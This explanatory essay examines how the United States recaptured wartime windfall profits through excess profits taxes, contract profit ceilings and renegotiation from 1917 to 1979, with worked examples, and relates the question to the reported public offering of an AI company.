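# Recapturing windfall gains from publicly underwritten AI development

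## What counts as a windfall, and when the public has a claim to it

Windfall recapture is when a government takes back part of a company's profit because it judges that the profit came from circumstances or public money rather than the company's own work. The United States did this to its military suppliers for much of the twentieth century. Between 1917 and 1979, Congress taxed wartime profits at special rates, capped the profit on warships and aircraft, and let officials review contractors' earnings afterwards and demand some back. The idea has returned with artificial intelligence (AI). On June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the stock of the big AI companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

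Jack & Heintz, a maker of military airplane starters in Bedford, Ohio, began with a $4 million federal loan. Time's *Wonderful Man*, an account of House Naval Affairs Committee hearings in early 1942, gives the figures that made the firm notorious. A starter cost $272 to make, and the government paid $600. When the Navy asked for a lower price on a second contract, pointing out that the firm had moved to mass production, the firm refused. Its president's salary was $25,000 at the start of 1941, but he received $145,854 that year, and his secretary received $39,356. Time reported that nine months after the scandal the company was the world's largest maker of aviation starters and automatic pilots. The historian Mark Wilson's *A War Baby with Colic* describes the firm as the central example in a national struggle over how much wartime profit was legitimate.

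Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, priced its initial public offering in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was more than 50 percent above the $965 billion valuation that analysts had examined in PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) a few months earlier. Federal agencies had been among its customers, but early in 2026 President Trump ordered all of them to stop using its technology.

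Jack & Heintz borrowed from the government and sold to it, while Anthropic has many other customers. The $1.5 trillion is what investors will pay for earnings they expect, whereas the wartime statutes dealt with money that a contractor had already earned. PitchBook calculated that even the lower valuation assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

### Normal, windfall and excessive

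Work is publicly underwritten when government pays for it or reduces its risk through contracts, grants, loans, guarantees, tax relief, or the use of public facilities, equipment, land or research. Both companies fit this description, but to very different degrees.

Normal profit is the minimum return needed to keep capital in a line of business, allowing for risk. Above-normal profit is anything beyond that, and windfall profit is the part of it that comes from circumstances rather than the firm's own efficiency or risk-taking. Excessive profit is a legal term for the part of a contractor's profit that a statute allowed the government to take back. It can include profits that aren't windfalls and leave out some that are.

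"Profit" also needs defining. An accountant subtracts the firm's costs from its revenue. An economist also subtracts what the owners' money could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. *An Economic Perspective on the Law of Excessive Profits Recovery*, a 1978 comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, gives an example in which the result depends on which definition is used. Two firms make the same product, one with outdated machinery and the other with the most modern.

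| | Old machinery | Modern machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Accounting profit | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit as a share of sales | 1% | 20% |
| Owners' capital | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Profit as a share of capital | 10% | 10% |

If owners could earn 10 percent elsewhere for the same risk, both firms are earning only a normal profit, and their economic profit is zero. An official who looked at sales would still target the second firm. If the going return were 8 percent, the first firm's economic profit would be $2,000 and the second's $40,000, far less than the second's accounting profit of $200,000.

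Jack & Heintz reported a net profit of 10 percent. Edmund Toland, the committee's counsel, calculated about 100 percent after disallowing as costs the salaries and bonuses he thought exorbitant. Public capital makes profit even harder to measure. A contractor that runs a government-owned factory may have almost none of its own money in the business, so profit as a percentage of its investment is not a useful measure. For such firms, the Chicago comment uses profit as a share of sales instead.

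### Five causes of above-normal profit

A firm can earn above-normal profits without anything having gone wrong. The Chicago comment gives five reasons a firm might earn such profits and assesses, for each, whether recapture would make the use of resources more or less efficient.

The case for recapture is easiest to make for monopoly profits. A seller without rivals charges more than the competitive price, so some buyers switch to a product they like less. Firms also spend money to win and protect monopolies, and consumers get nothing for that spending. The comment favors recapture, which reduces the profit firms can gain from a monopoly.

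The same applies to purchases under duress. The comment uses "duress" more broadly than a lawyer would. Besides forced agreements, it includes purchases by a buyer who has no time to find the competitive price or check the seller's cost figures for deliberate padding. Contractors had a reason to pad those figures because negotiators generally set profit as a percentage of cost or estimated cost. Duress is much less likely with a standard commercial item that has a well-known price, and the comment rules it out where firms have bid competitively.

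Gains from wrong cost estimates are different. Nobody can predict very well what a new kind of weapon will cost, or how cheap a part will become once orders grow. Under a fixed-price contract, which pays an agreed price whatever the work costs, the firm keeps the savings when costs come in low and covers the overrun when they come in high. The comment treats the gain as the reward for taking that risk, unless the firm inflated its estimate on purpose. If the government takes back the gains but leaves firms with the losses, the contract becomes a bad bet, and firms can be expected to ask for more at the start or stay away.

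Sudden demand, which the comment calls industry disequilibrium, pushes prices above their long-run level because an industry takes time to expand. The high price directs scarce goods to the buyers who value them most and attracts the new capital that eventually lowers the price. Recapture would weaken both effects.

High profits can also come from superior efficiency. Where one price prevails, a firm with lower costs than its rivals earns more, and may do so for years. *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, a 1943 article by the Navy procurement lawyers Hensel and McClung, describes an example from the First World War. The War Industries Board set raw material prices fairly high to keep less efficient producers running, so low-cost producers made large profits. If a government takes all of that extra profit, it also removes much of the incentive to keep costs low.

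On this analysis, recapture does no economic harm when the profit came from monopoly or duress, and some harm in the other cases. The conclusion looks least secure for sudden demand in an actual war. Prices direct resources well when many buyers compete and capital can move. In wartime the government was the dominant buyer, decided who got materials first, could order manufacturers to fill its orders, and built some factories itself. High prices therefore had a smaller role in directing production, but Hensel and McClung stress that the country still relied on the profit motive for fast and economical production.

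The Jack & Heintz starter shows how hard it is to tell what caused a profit. If the parties fixed the first price before anyone knew what mass production would do to costs, some of the $328 margin came from an honest misjudgment. The second contract is harder to excuse. The Navy needed starters and suspected that costs had fallen, but the company admitted the $272 figure only later, which is close to duress in the comment's sense. Some of the margin may also have come from good manufacturing, since the firm went on to outproduce everyone else.

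### Why the statutes reached further

Congress defined excessive profits much more broadly than gains from monopoly or duress. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 capped profit at a percentage of the contract price and treated every dollar above that ceiling as excessive, whatever the cause, while a monopolist who stayed under it kept everything. The Renegotiation Act of 1951 came nearer to the economists' position. Under it, the government reviewed a contractor's profits after the firm had earned them and reclaimed the part it found excessive. The Act directed officials to look favorably on efficiency and to weigh the risk that a firm had assumed, but they could still take profits that came from wrong cost estimates or sudden demand. A 1951 House report stated that renegotiation was aimed at precisely those contracts whose costs nobody could estimate accurately.

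The Chicago comment explains this by a looser idea of duress. War weakens the government's bargaining position, and Congress thought contractors should not gain from that, even if no particular firm had coerced the government. Tracing every firm's profit to its cause would also have been impossible to administer, so any workable system had to start from what comparable firms earned and then let a firm explain why it earned more.

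Hensel and McClung, both lawyers, argued more bluntly that the purpose of profit limits was hardly economic. In their view, price limits keep down the cost of a war, while profit limits protect morale, because soldiers and taxpayers will not put up with contractors getting rich. They conceded that a one percent difference in profits would have only a small effect on the national economy, but thought it would create more millionaires than the whole First World War had.

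### Grounds for a public claim

The public does not have a right to a profit merely because a government can take it without doing economic damage. The case for such a right rests on several grounds, which do not all apply to the same companies.

One argument for a public claim is that the public paid. Toland noticed that Jack & Heintz had put $900,000 into defense bonds and remarked, "They are buying Government bonds with Government money." This argument is weak, since every supplier's money comes from its customers. It is stronger when the public has supplied capital as well as bought the goods. Whoever supplies capital normally expects a return on it, so the 1951 Act required officials to consider how much of a contractor's capital was public. But a lender's usual return is interest, so a $4 million loan does not by itself entitle the public to a share of the profits.

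A claim based on the risk the public bore is stronger, because part of any normal profit is compensation for risk. If the government reimburses a firm's costs or guarantees its debts, the firm carries less risk, and a smaller profit is normal for it. By the same reasoning, a larger profit is normal for a firm that risked its own money. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, a wartime statement of the manufacturers' case, cited Boeing as an example, since it had developed the Flying Fortress bomber with its own capital. After taxes and renegotiation, Boeing kept a smaller share of its 1942 sales than the 8.3 percent that General Motors kept.

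Another case is a buyer who has no choice. The Navy was in this position before 1917, when it was buying armor plate at $574 to $671 a ton. In 1897 Congress decided that this price was unreasonable and set a limit of $300, but the manufacturers refused to produce at that price. Congress raised the limit to $400 when the Spanish-American War broke out, returned it to $300 in 1899, again got no acceptable bids, and finally left the price to the judgment of the Secretary of the Navy. The government is not in that position with Anthropic, since the President could write in his order about the company, "We don't need it, we don't want it," as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

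The argument that moved the public most was fairness in an emergency. Time wrote in 1942 of a "tacit covenant" that no one should profiteer from the war. That view drew on memories of the First World War. The after-tax income of major firms had risen from $4.7 billion in 1913 to $8.0 billion in 1917, according to a Treasury study cited in *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), a history of renegotiation. In December 1943 a New York lawyer wrote to Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, that excessive profits must be impossible while "the cream of our youth are suffering and dying". This argument doesn't require a monopoly or any fault on the contractor's part, but it does require an emergency. Even then, most contractors were not profiteers. When the Naval Affairs Committee reported on some 1,200 Navy suppliers, Time's *The Profiteering* judged the results "far from shocking".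 The AI boom involves no draft, so anyone who wants to apply this argument to AI companies has to point to some comparable sacrifice.

The main reply to all of these is that the government agreed to the price, and that settled what each side owed. If costs had run over on a fixed-price job, the contractor would have taken the loss. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused to release the government from shipbuilding contracts it had made with Bethlehem Steel in the First World War. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion granted that war profiteering was a recurrent evil, but held that it was up to Congress, not the Court, to legislate against it. Ordinary taxation strengthens the reply, since it already gives the public a share of any profit. When the Navy renegotiated the 1942 profits of Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, it set a refund of $3.25 million. The refund cost the company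 only about $600,000 net, because high wartime taxes would have taken the rest.

The strength of this reply depends on how the parties arrived at the price. It is close to decisive after open bidding on a standard product, but much weaker after a rushed negotiation in which only the seller knew the costs. It also does not cover support that carried no price, such as a research grant. The objection to recapture in that case is that the government could have asked for shares or a repayment clause when it provided the money. A company that accepted such terms would have little reason to complain later. Congress did not always wait for such consent. The War Revenue Act of October 1917 applied retroactively, and over the next six decades Congress alternated among taxes, ceilings and renegotiation.

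| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1917 | Excess profits tax (March); War Revenue Act (October) |
| 1919 | Revenue Act of 1918, with a war-profits tax |
| 1921 | Excess profits tax expires |
| 1934 | Vinson-Trammell Act |
| 1936 | Merchant Marine Act |
| 1940 | Excess Profits Tax Act |
| 1942 | First renegotiation statute |
| 1943 | Renegotiation Act of 1943 |
| 1950 | Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950 |
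| 1951 | Renegotiation Act of 1951 |
| 1976 | Renegotiation Act lapses; Vinson-Trammell ceilings return |
| 1979 | Funding for the Renegotiation Board ends |

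## Excess profits taxes in three wars

The excess profits tax was the first tool Congress used and the one with the widest reach. It applied to corporations in nearly every trade, whereas profit ceilings and renegotiation applied only to firms that did government work. The United States levied one in each world war and another during the Korean War, and all three worked the same way. A company calculated its profit for the year, subtracted a credit (the profit the law treated as normal) and paid a special rate on the rest. A company with a profit of $1,000,000 and a credit of $700,000 would owe $150,000 at a 50 percent rate.

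In principle, a tax on profit above the normal return need not discourage investment. *Excess Profit Taxes* (Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon, 2022), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains why. This economic profit is Y − W − δK − rK, where Y is revenue, W is wages and other running costs, K is capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and r is the normal return. A firm adds capital until the last unit brings in just r + δ. The tax takes the same fraction of economic profit whatever the firm invests, so the most profitable amount of investment stays the same. An ordinary corporate income tax doesn't let firms deduct the normal return on shareholders' money, so the last unit has to bring in δ + r/(1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate. If the normal return is 10 percent and the tax rate is 40 percent, a project that shareholders finance must earn 16.7 percent after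 depreciation to be worth doing.

All this depends on a credit equal to the normal return, which nobody can observe. Congress tried two substitutes.

### Past earnings or invested capital

One method treated a company's average profit in a few pre-war years as normal and taxed the increase. The other set normal profit as a percentage of invested capital, roughly the money shareholders had put in plus the profits the company had kept. The past-earnings method targets wartime gains, while the invested-capital method taxes any unusually high return, whether or not the war caused it.

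A past-earnings credit favors companies that were already very profitable before the war, even monopolies. The economist Carl Shoup noted in *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42* that such a company could earn 20 or even 100 percent on its capital and owe no excess profits tax, so long as it had earned as much before. Companies that were new or had gone through bad years do poorly under this credit. A capital credit suits railroads and steel mills, which have large plants and long histories, but hurts businesses that need little capital, such as Shoup's example of a corporation of fashion consultants.

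Judged by the Chicago comment's five causes of above-normal profit, the past-earnings credit is nearly backwards. It spares an established monopoly, whose profits a government can take without economic harm, and taxes gains from sudden demand and improved efficiency. But economic efficiency was not the tax's main purpose. The Senate Finance Committee's report on the Korean War bill, *Excess Profits Tax Act of 1950* (1950), described it as primarily a tax on profit increases from the fighting and military spending. The capital credit was meant to guarantee a minimum return to companies whose recent years had been poor.

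### 1917 to 1921

Congress first measured excess profits against capital. The law of March 1917 imposed an 8 percent tax on profits above the sum of $5,000 and an 8 percent return on capital, not counting borrowed money. According to *Excess Profits Taxation* (Leibowitz and Zaritsky, 1974), a history written for Congress, the October 1917 law set rates of 20 to 60 percent and measured excess profits mainly against a company's average profits in 1911 to 1913, with capital as the fallback for firms that lacked a full pre-war record. It also contained the first relief provisions, for firms whose results were out of line with others in their trade.

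In May 1918 President Wilson told Congress that taxes could reach the profiteering that conscience and patriotism did not restrain. Congress responded with the Revenue Act of 1918, which became law in February 1919, after the fighting had ended. Under the act, companies calculated their tax in two ways and paid the larger amount. The first calculation applied rates of 30 and 65 percent to profit above $3,000 plus 8 percent of capital. The second applied a rate of 80 percent to profit above the 1911 to 1913 average, adjusted for capital added since. High pre-war profits were therefore no longer enough to protect a very profitable company. Withrow (1942), in *The Control of War Profits in the United States and Canada*, concluded that the United States had left the control of war profits largely to the tax laws.

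The tax was hard to run. Arthur Ballantine, a former Assistant Secretary of the Treasury, said in 1931 that high rates, unclear rules and poor company records had caused long delays and many extra assessments and refunds. The tax ended in 1921.

### 1940 to 1945

In September 1939 President Roosevelt said that no American had "the moral right to profiteer" from the war in Europe. On July 1, 1940, he asked Congress for a steeply graduated excess profits tax (Tax Notes, 2022). Two earlier inquiries had disagreed about how to measure excess profits. The Nye Committee, a Senate inquiry into the arms industry, wanted the government to define a reasonable profit, while the War Policies Commission wanted to use a pre-war standard. In 1932 the commission had proposed a 95 percent tax on income above the average of the previous three years (Smith, *The United States Renegotiation Board*, 1969).

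The law of October 8, 1940 let an established corporation use whichever credit gave it the smaller tax, the reverse of the 1918 rule. Shoup wrote that the Treasury tried to get the choice back for the government and Congress resisted strenuously. He thought Congress wanted to protect the value of existing shares and to ensure that industries depressed in the 1930s, such as steel and railroads, made a certain minimum profit from the war.

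Congress then rewrote the tax almost every year. At first a company deducted its ordinary income tax before calculating its excess profits. From 1941 it calculated the excess profits tax first and paid ordinary tax on what remained, which made much more profit subject to the higher rate. The top rate rose from 50 percent in 1940 to 90 percent in 1942 and 95 percent under the Revenue Act of 1943. A cap limited a corporation's combined income and excess profits taxes to 80 percent of its income.

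Companies could also get some of the tax back in two ways. The government promised to return 10 percent of the excess profits tax after the war, which cut the 95 percent rate to 85.5 percent. The 1942 law let a company carry an unused credit back two years. If its profit fell below its credit in 1946, it could use the shortfall to reclaim tax it had paid for 1944. In 1945 Congress sped up both refunds to give companies cash for returning to peacetime production, and later that year it repealed the tax. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson had argued strongly against keeping it, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group critical of such taxes.

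### 1950 to 1953

The Korean War tax applied from July 1, 1950 through the end of 1953. It added 30 percentage points to the ordinary rate of 47 percent, so a corporation paid 77 percent on its excess profits. The House wanted an overall cap of 67 percent of income, and the Senate committee wanted 60 percent. The compromise was 62 percent, according to the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Summary of H. R. 9827* (1950).

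Congress counted only 85 percent of past earnings this time because the base years, 1946 to 1949, had been boom years. It also raised the return it allowed on capital and replaced the flat exemption of the Second World War with a minimum credit of $25,000. A flat exemption reduces every company's tax, while a minimum credit helps only companies whose own credit would be lower, so Congress could make it much larger without losing more revenue.

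| | 1940 law | After the Revenue Act of 1943 | 1950 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate on excess profits | 25% to 50% | 95% | 30%, on top of ordinary tax |
| Credit from past earnings | 95% of the 1936–39 average | 95% of the 1936–39 average, with the worst year adjusted upward | 85% of the average of the best three years in 1946–49 |
| Credit from capital | 8% | 8% of the first $5 million, 6% of the next $5 million, 5% above that | 12%, 10% and 8% on the same brackets |
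| Share of borrowed money counted as capital | Half | Half | Three-quarters |
| Provision for small companies | $5,000 exemption | $10,000 exemption | $25,000 minimum credit |
| Cap on combined taxes | None | 80% of income | 62% of income |
| Post-war refund | None | 10% of the tax | None |

### Two firms with the same profit

Suppose two corporations each earned $1 million in 1944. One is an old steel mill with $15 million of invested capital and an average profit of $400,000 a year from 1936 to 1939. The other is a young instrument maker with $1 million of invested capital and profits of $40,000, $80,000, $120,000 and $160,000 in those four years.

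The mill chooses the capital credit, which is 8 percent of its first $5 million of capital, 6 percent of the next $5 million and 5 percent of the last $5 million, or $950,000 in all. For the instrument maker, 8 percent of capital is only $80,000, so it uses past earnings. A special formula for growing companies takes average earnings in the last two base years, $140,000, and adds half the increase over the average for the first two, which was $60,000. The result is $180,000, but the formula caps it at earnings in the best single year, $160,000. The credit is 95 percent of that, or $152,000.

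| | Steel mill | Instrument maker |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Credit | $950,000 | $152,000 |
| Exemption | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Excess profit | $40,000 | $838,000 |
| Tax at 95% | $38,000 | $796,100 |
| Tax after the 80% cap | $38,000 | $735,200 |
| Excess profits tax after the 10% refund | $34,200 | $661,680 |
| Ordinary tax at 40% on the rest of the profit | $384,000 | $64,800 |
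| Total tax | $418,200 | $726,480 |

The instrument maker owes 19 times as much excess profits tax as the mill. Whether this is unfair depends on what the tax is for. The mill's profit rose $600,000 above its pre-war average, and the special tax took less than 6 percent of the rise, a poor result for a tax on war profits. But the mill earned only 6.7 percent on its capital before tax. The instrument maker earned 100 percent before tax and 27 percent after it, so the tax did not ruin its owners. But it limits the company's growth, because a small company that expands out of its own profits has only $273,520 left to invest.

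Under the 1950 law, the mill's credit would have been $1.5 million and it would have owed no excess profits tax. The 62 percent cap would have limited the instrument maker's total tax bill to about $620,000.

### What the taxes raised

Ballantine estimated that the First World War taxes raised about $6.9 billion through 1921. Taxes, mainly the war and excess profits taxes, took about 70 percent of the increase in average profits above pre-war levels.

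The 1940 tax yielded $164 million in fiscal 1941 and $1.6 billion in fiscal 1942, by Shoup's figures, and the government's budget estimates for the next two years were $5.7 billion and $10.3 billion. Shoup attributed much of the increase to the 1941 decision to calculate the excess profits tax before ordinary tax. In 1943 the tax brought in about 22 percent of all federal receipts, according to Hebous and colleagues. Britain's version in the First World War raised an even larger share, 32 percent of government revenue in 1918.

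Before anyone had paid the Korean War tax, the Joint Committee forecast that it would raise $2.7 billion a year at 1950 profit levels, from about 70,000 corporations.

Companies did well even as excess profits taxes raised large sums for the Treasury. According to Smith, 120 steel companies earned an average return of 28.7 percent in 1917, about four times their 1915 rate. In Britain, the average pre-tax return on equity rose from 10.1 percent before the First World War to 25.8 percent during it. After tax, it rose from 9.8 to 14.8 percent, so the tax removed most of the gain but still left shareholders better off than in peacetime.

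### Investment and waste

Companies expanded during the First World War despite the excess profits tax. *Financing investment spikes in the years surrounding World War I*, a study of American firms, documents a sharp rise in spending on plant and working capital while the tax was in force. The tax favored money from shareholders over borrowing, yet firms that needed outside funds mostly borrowed, then paid down the debt after the war. Wartime demand evidently outweighed the tax, though this does not show how much firms would have invested without it.

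*Corporate taxes, leverage, and investment* (Fliers, de Jong and van Stiphout-Kramer, 2024) examines the 55 percent profit tax that the Nazi occupiers imposed in the Netherlands. Dutch firms borrowed more because debt sheltered profit from the tax, and the more indebted firms invested more after the war. Because the tax fell on all profit, with no credit for a normal return, these results are only indirect evidence about the American laws.

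The treatment of new investment mattered a great deal under a past-earnings credit, because a new factory doesn't change what a company earned in 1938. The Second World War law added 8 percent of new money from shareholders to the credit, but nothing for loans or reinvested profits. A firm that expanded using its own profits could therefore face the full rate on everything the new plant earned. In 1950 Congress allowed 12 percent on most new capital, including retained profits, and counted three-quarters of new borrowing. The Senate committee explained that the emergency might last a long time and require much more productive capacity.

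A temporary tax can also cause too much investment. Hebous and colleagues give the example of a project that costs 100 and would lose 10 after ordinary tax. If a 20 percent excess profits tax applies this year and disappears next year, a company already paying the tax saves 20 by deducting the cost now, and pays no excess profits tax on the income later. The project now gains 10, so the government has in effect subsidized an investment that was not worth making. A company with no excess profits does not get this saving.

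At a net tax rate of 85.5 percent, an extra dollar of deductible advertising or bonuses cost a company's owners 14.5 cents. It cost them 28 cents where the 80 percent cap applied, and 60 cents if the company paid only the ordinary 40 percent tax. The stronger incentive to limit spending is probably the best argument for a cap, though Congress mainly defended it as protection for companies with inadequate credits. Canada went further than the United States and promised to return 20 percent of its tax after the war. Withrow wrote that this refund was the only reason left for a Canadian company subject to the tax to keep its costs down.

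### Avoidance and relief

A credit based on capital gives companies a reason to increase their capital, at least on paper. Under the Second World War law, half of any loan counted as capital, and half the interest was deductible. A small company that borrowed at 2 percent could shield income equal to 5 percent of the loan, so borrowing could be profitable even if the company left the money idle. The 1950 law counted only debts that a company had taken on in good faith for its business.

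Shoup described other ways to reduce the tax. The owners of a prosperous business could sell its assets to another corporation, pay at most 25 percent tax on the capital gain, and give the business a much higher invested capital figure for every later year. A corporation that had raised $25 million from shareholders and lost $15 million of it could still report $25 million of invested capital, but transferring its assets would cut the figure to $10 million, so some companies put off important reorganizations. Others stopped being corporations, because the tax did not apply to partnerships or sole proprietors. Shoup had the impression that this was common in women's garment manufacturing.

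The greatest difficulty was how to tax companies whose pre-war earnings were unrepresentative. Section 722 of the tax code, which Congress widened radically in 1942, let a company replace its actual pre-war earnings with what it would have earned under normal conditions. Official examples included a company that switched from snuff to cigars and a distillery whose whisky was still aging. Companies could also claim relief for a flood or a price war. Section 722 claims could require estimating what a company would have earned in 1936 with its 1939 products and managers, and the law had no definite standard for doing so. Shoup objected that a flood may only postpone sales, and that price wars are normal in many industries. Thousands of companies appealed when the tax authorities rejected their claims, according to Leibowitz and Zaritsky.

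Shoup blamed a very high rate combined with a narrow definition of excess. At 90 percent or more, a mistake in the credit could ruin a company, so Congress could not refuse relief. He suggested that a capital credit of 12 percent, instead of 5 to 8 percent, would have prevented much of the pressure for relief. In 1950 Congress adopted 12 percent for the first $5 million, lowered the rate and wrote automatic formulas for many hardship cases. This worked less well than hoped, because the relief rules were so complex that they still produced many appeals and lawsuits.

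### The tax in modern form

Recent economists have mostly preferred the capital method. In the design that Hebous and colleagues favor, a company with $1,000,000 of assets and earnings of $120,000 before interest would subtract an allowance of 10 percent of assets and pay tax on the remaining $20,000. They prefer a permanent tax because a company can wait for a temporary one to expire. Ideally, they would have it replace the corporate income tax.

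A 10 percent tax on the worldwide excess profits of multinationals, on top of existing taxes, would raise about $400 billion a year, or 16 percent of global corporate tax revenue, according to estimates based on the accounts of about 40,000 companies. If the new system only replaced existing tax on those profits, at existing rates, the gain would be about 4 percent. The estimates assume that companies would not react, and they leave out oil, gas and mining, where many countries already tax excess profits.

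The choice of credit still greatly affects how much profit counts as excess. In the pandemic year 2020, excess profit among large listed companies was more than twice as high under the capital method as under a comparison with their 2015 to 2019 average. A modern tax also has to deal with patents, trademarks and other assets that are hard to value and easy to move between countries. A company could overstate its assets to enlarge its allowance, or report its profits in a low-tax country. The IMF paper proposes measuring profit worldwide and dividing the revenue among countries by sales. Hebous also argues for international coordination in a later policy brief, *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*

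### Why Congress did not rely on the tax alone

By early 1942 many members of Congress thought that the 1940 tax was not controlling profits on war contracts. One weakness was that it did nothing to limit costs. Many war contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a fee, which gave contractors little reason to economize, and a tax on profit cannot recover money a company has already spent. The salaries and bonuses at Jack & Heintz reduced the company's taxable profit unless tax officials disallowed them.

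The credit was another weakness, because a contractor with a large enough one, like the steel mill in the example, could charge the Navy far too much and still owe little excess profits tax. The law taxed profits from government contracts the same as other profits, and Shoup pointed out that once rates reached 90 percent, there was little room for a special surcharge on contractors.

The First World War did not help the case for taxes. Hensel and McClung reported that several congressional committees had judged that war's taxes, price controls and cost-plus contracts all ineffective at limiting profits. Ballantine's estimate that taxes had absorbed 70 percent of the rise in profits seems to conflict with this, but a tax can take most of the average increase and still leave some contractors with fortunes, which drew the news coverage.

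Taxes also act too late to make weapons cheaper. Withrow thought careful purchasing and fixed profit limits were better at holding down the government's costs. In April 1942 Congress gave officials the power to renegotiate individual contracts, which Withrow thought would have been unnecessary if the earlier methods had worked. The excess profits tax stayed in force alongside renegotiation, and contractors received credit for taxes they had already paid on the profits they returned.

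## Fixed limits on contract profit

Before Congress returned to the excess profits tax in 1940, it tried writing a profit limit into the contracts. Under the Vinson-Trammell Act of March 1934, a company that built a warship or naval aircraft could keep a profit of up to 10 percent of the contract price and owed any profit above that to the Treasury. This avoided arguments over pre-war earnings and invested capital, but it let a company increase its permitted profit by increasing its costs.

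The Act was mainly a shipbuilding law. *Ship Shaping* (Carroll, 2024), a study of naval procurement in the 1930s, reports that half of the yards that predated the First World War closed or stopped building new ships between the wars, and that many others took contracts at a loss. Carroll concludes that naval officers wrote the bill, and that Representative Carl Vinson introduced it as his own to get around the President's budget director. The bill's critics in Congress were concerned about war profits. Two weeks after the Act became law, the Senate set up the Nye Committee to investigate arms makers.

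### What a contractor agreed to

Section 3 of Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934) sets out the terms. On finishing the work, the contractor had to send the Navy a sworn report of the price, cost and profit. It had to open its books to inspectors and hold its subcontractors to the same conditions. It could not split up a job to get under the $10,000 threshold. If the contractor did not pay the excess profit, the Treasury could collect it like unpaid income tax.

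Suppose a yard built a destroyer for $4.2 million and the Navy paid $5 million. The yard's $800,000 profit exceeded the $500,000 ceiling by $300,000. The Act gave credit for income tax paid on the excess, so a yard that had already paid $45,000 owed another $255,000.

At first the limit applied to each contract separately. A shipyard that made $900,000 on one $5 million ship and lost $300,000 on another had to give up $400,000 of the gain, which left it $200,000 on $10 million of work. In 1936 Congress let companies combine all the contracts of a year and deduct the previous year's net loss. The yard would then have kept its full combined profit of $600,000, which was well below the ceiling. In 1939 Congress extended the limit to Army aircraft, raised it to 12 percent for all military aircraft, and let a company that earned less than 12 percent in one year add the shortfall to its allowance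 over the next four.

### Why the ceiling rewarded higher costs

Suppose the Navy agrees to pay $10 million for a ship that a yard can build for $8 million. The yard may keep 10 percent of the price, or $1 million, and must repay the rest of its $2 million profit. If it spends another $1 million on managers' bonuses, or charges $1 million of overhead from its civilian work to the ship, it owes nothing and its owners are no worse off. The yard therefore gains nothing by cutting costs below $9 million.

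Contractors also have a reason to spend more because higher costs can raise the profit allowed on the next contract. If officials base the new price on what the last ship cost, the highest price that avoids an excess profit is that cost divided by 0.9, which allows a profit of one-ninth of the cost. A ship that costs $9 million allows a profit of $1 million, and one that costs $10.8 million allows $1.2 million.

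Congress had already outlawed most cost-plus-a-percentage contracts, which had the same defect. When wages and material prices rose in 1917, contractors refused to accept fixed prices, so the government paid their costs plus a percentage. At 10 percent, a contractor earned 10 cents for every extra dollar it spent. An interdepartmental conference condemned the practice in July 1917 and recommended a fixed dollar fee instead, according to Hensel and McClung. Smith describes the ban as the only legislation to come out of the early post-war inquiries into profiteering. When the government tried to encourage savings under fixed-fee contracts with a bonus for beating the cost estimate, contractors had a reason to inflate the estimate.

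Competition could limit this padding. Smith writes that most peacetime contracts under the ceiling were cost-plus, but Hensel and McClung describe competitive bidding as the main safeguard on prices until 1940. A yard that padded its bid could lose the job, and one that earned less than 10 percent still kept every dollar it saved. The ceiling encouraged waste mainly among companies that expected to exceed it and had little competition. The 1934 Act partly addressed weak competition by reserving every other ship for government yards, unless the President decided otherwise, and by letting the President use government factories if a sole supplier asked too much for an aircraft.

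### Meetings about costs and unaudited reports

The Senate investigators found that shipbuilders, large suppliers and their comptrollers had met soon after the Act passed to discuss how to get it interpreted in their favor. "The main question was how to increase costs," the investigators wrote in a 1935 report that Smith quotes. The Act had left the Treasury and the Navy to decide by June 30, 1934, how to calculate profit, so the companies had a few weeks to influence the method. Increasing costs may therefore have meant getting more items counted as costs, rather than spending more. Either way, the company would report a smaller profit and owe the Treasury less.

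According to Smith, government auditors left most of the figures contractors reported unverified because they lacked time, money and expertise. Even honest figures could be disputed. The Secretary of the Navy had observed in 1917 that "hardly any two accountants would agree exactly" on the actual cost of a contract. The Merchant Marine Act of 1936, which put the same 10 percent limit on merchant ships built for the government, restricted one way of padding costs by excluding the part of any salary above $25,000. Under that rule, about $121,000 of what Jack & Heintz paid its president in 1941 would have counted as profit.

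Suppliers of raw materials may have escaped the limit. In August 1942 the Board of Tax Appeals ruled in a case brought by the Aluminum Company of America that "subcontract" had a narrow meaning. A War Department memorandum in the Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942) proposed a similar definition, excluding raw materials and standard commercial goods, for the new renegotiation law.

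By the end of that month the Treasury had assessed only about $7.45 million on Navy ships and aircraft, and far less on Army aircraft. The excess profits tax had raised more than 200 times as much in fiscal 1942 alone, though from companies of every kind. Hensel and McClung called the Act a failure even in peacetime. The meetings and unchecked reports are better evidence for that than the small sum, because the Treasury would have collected nothing if every contractor had kept within the ceiling.

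### The summer of 1940

On June 28, 1940, days after the fall of France, Congress lowered the ceiling on contract profit in a law known as the Speed-Up Act. A contractor could now keep as profit 8 percent of the price or 8.7 percent of the cost, whichever was lower. The two limits were about equal when a company earned exactly 8 percent of the price, but if it cut its costs further, the limit based on cost fell too. The law's other provisions were meant to get weapons built faster. One let the Navy negotiate contracts instead of taking bids, according to the summary in the U.S. Code's *War and Defense Contract Acts* (1958).

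| Cost of a $10 million contract | Profit before the limit | Kept under 10% (ships) | Kept under 12% (aircraft) | Kept under the June 1940 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.5 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $9.2 million | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| $9.0 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $783,000 |
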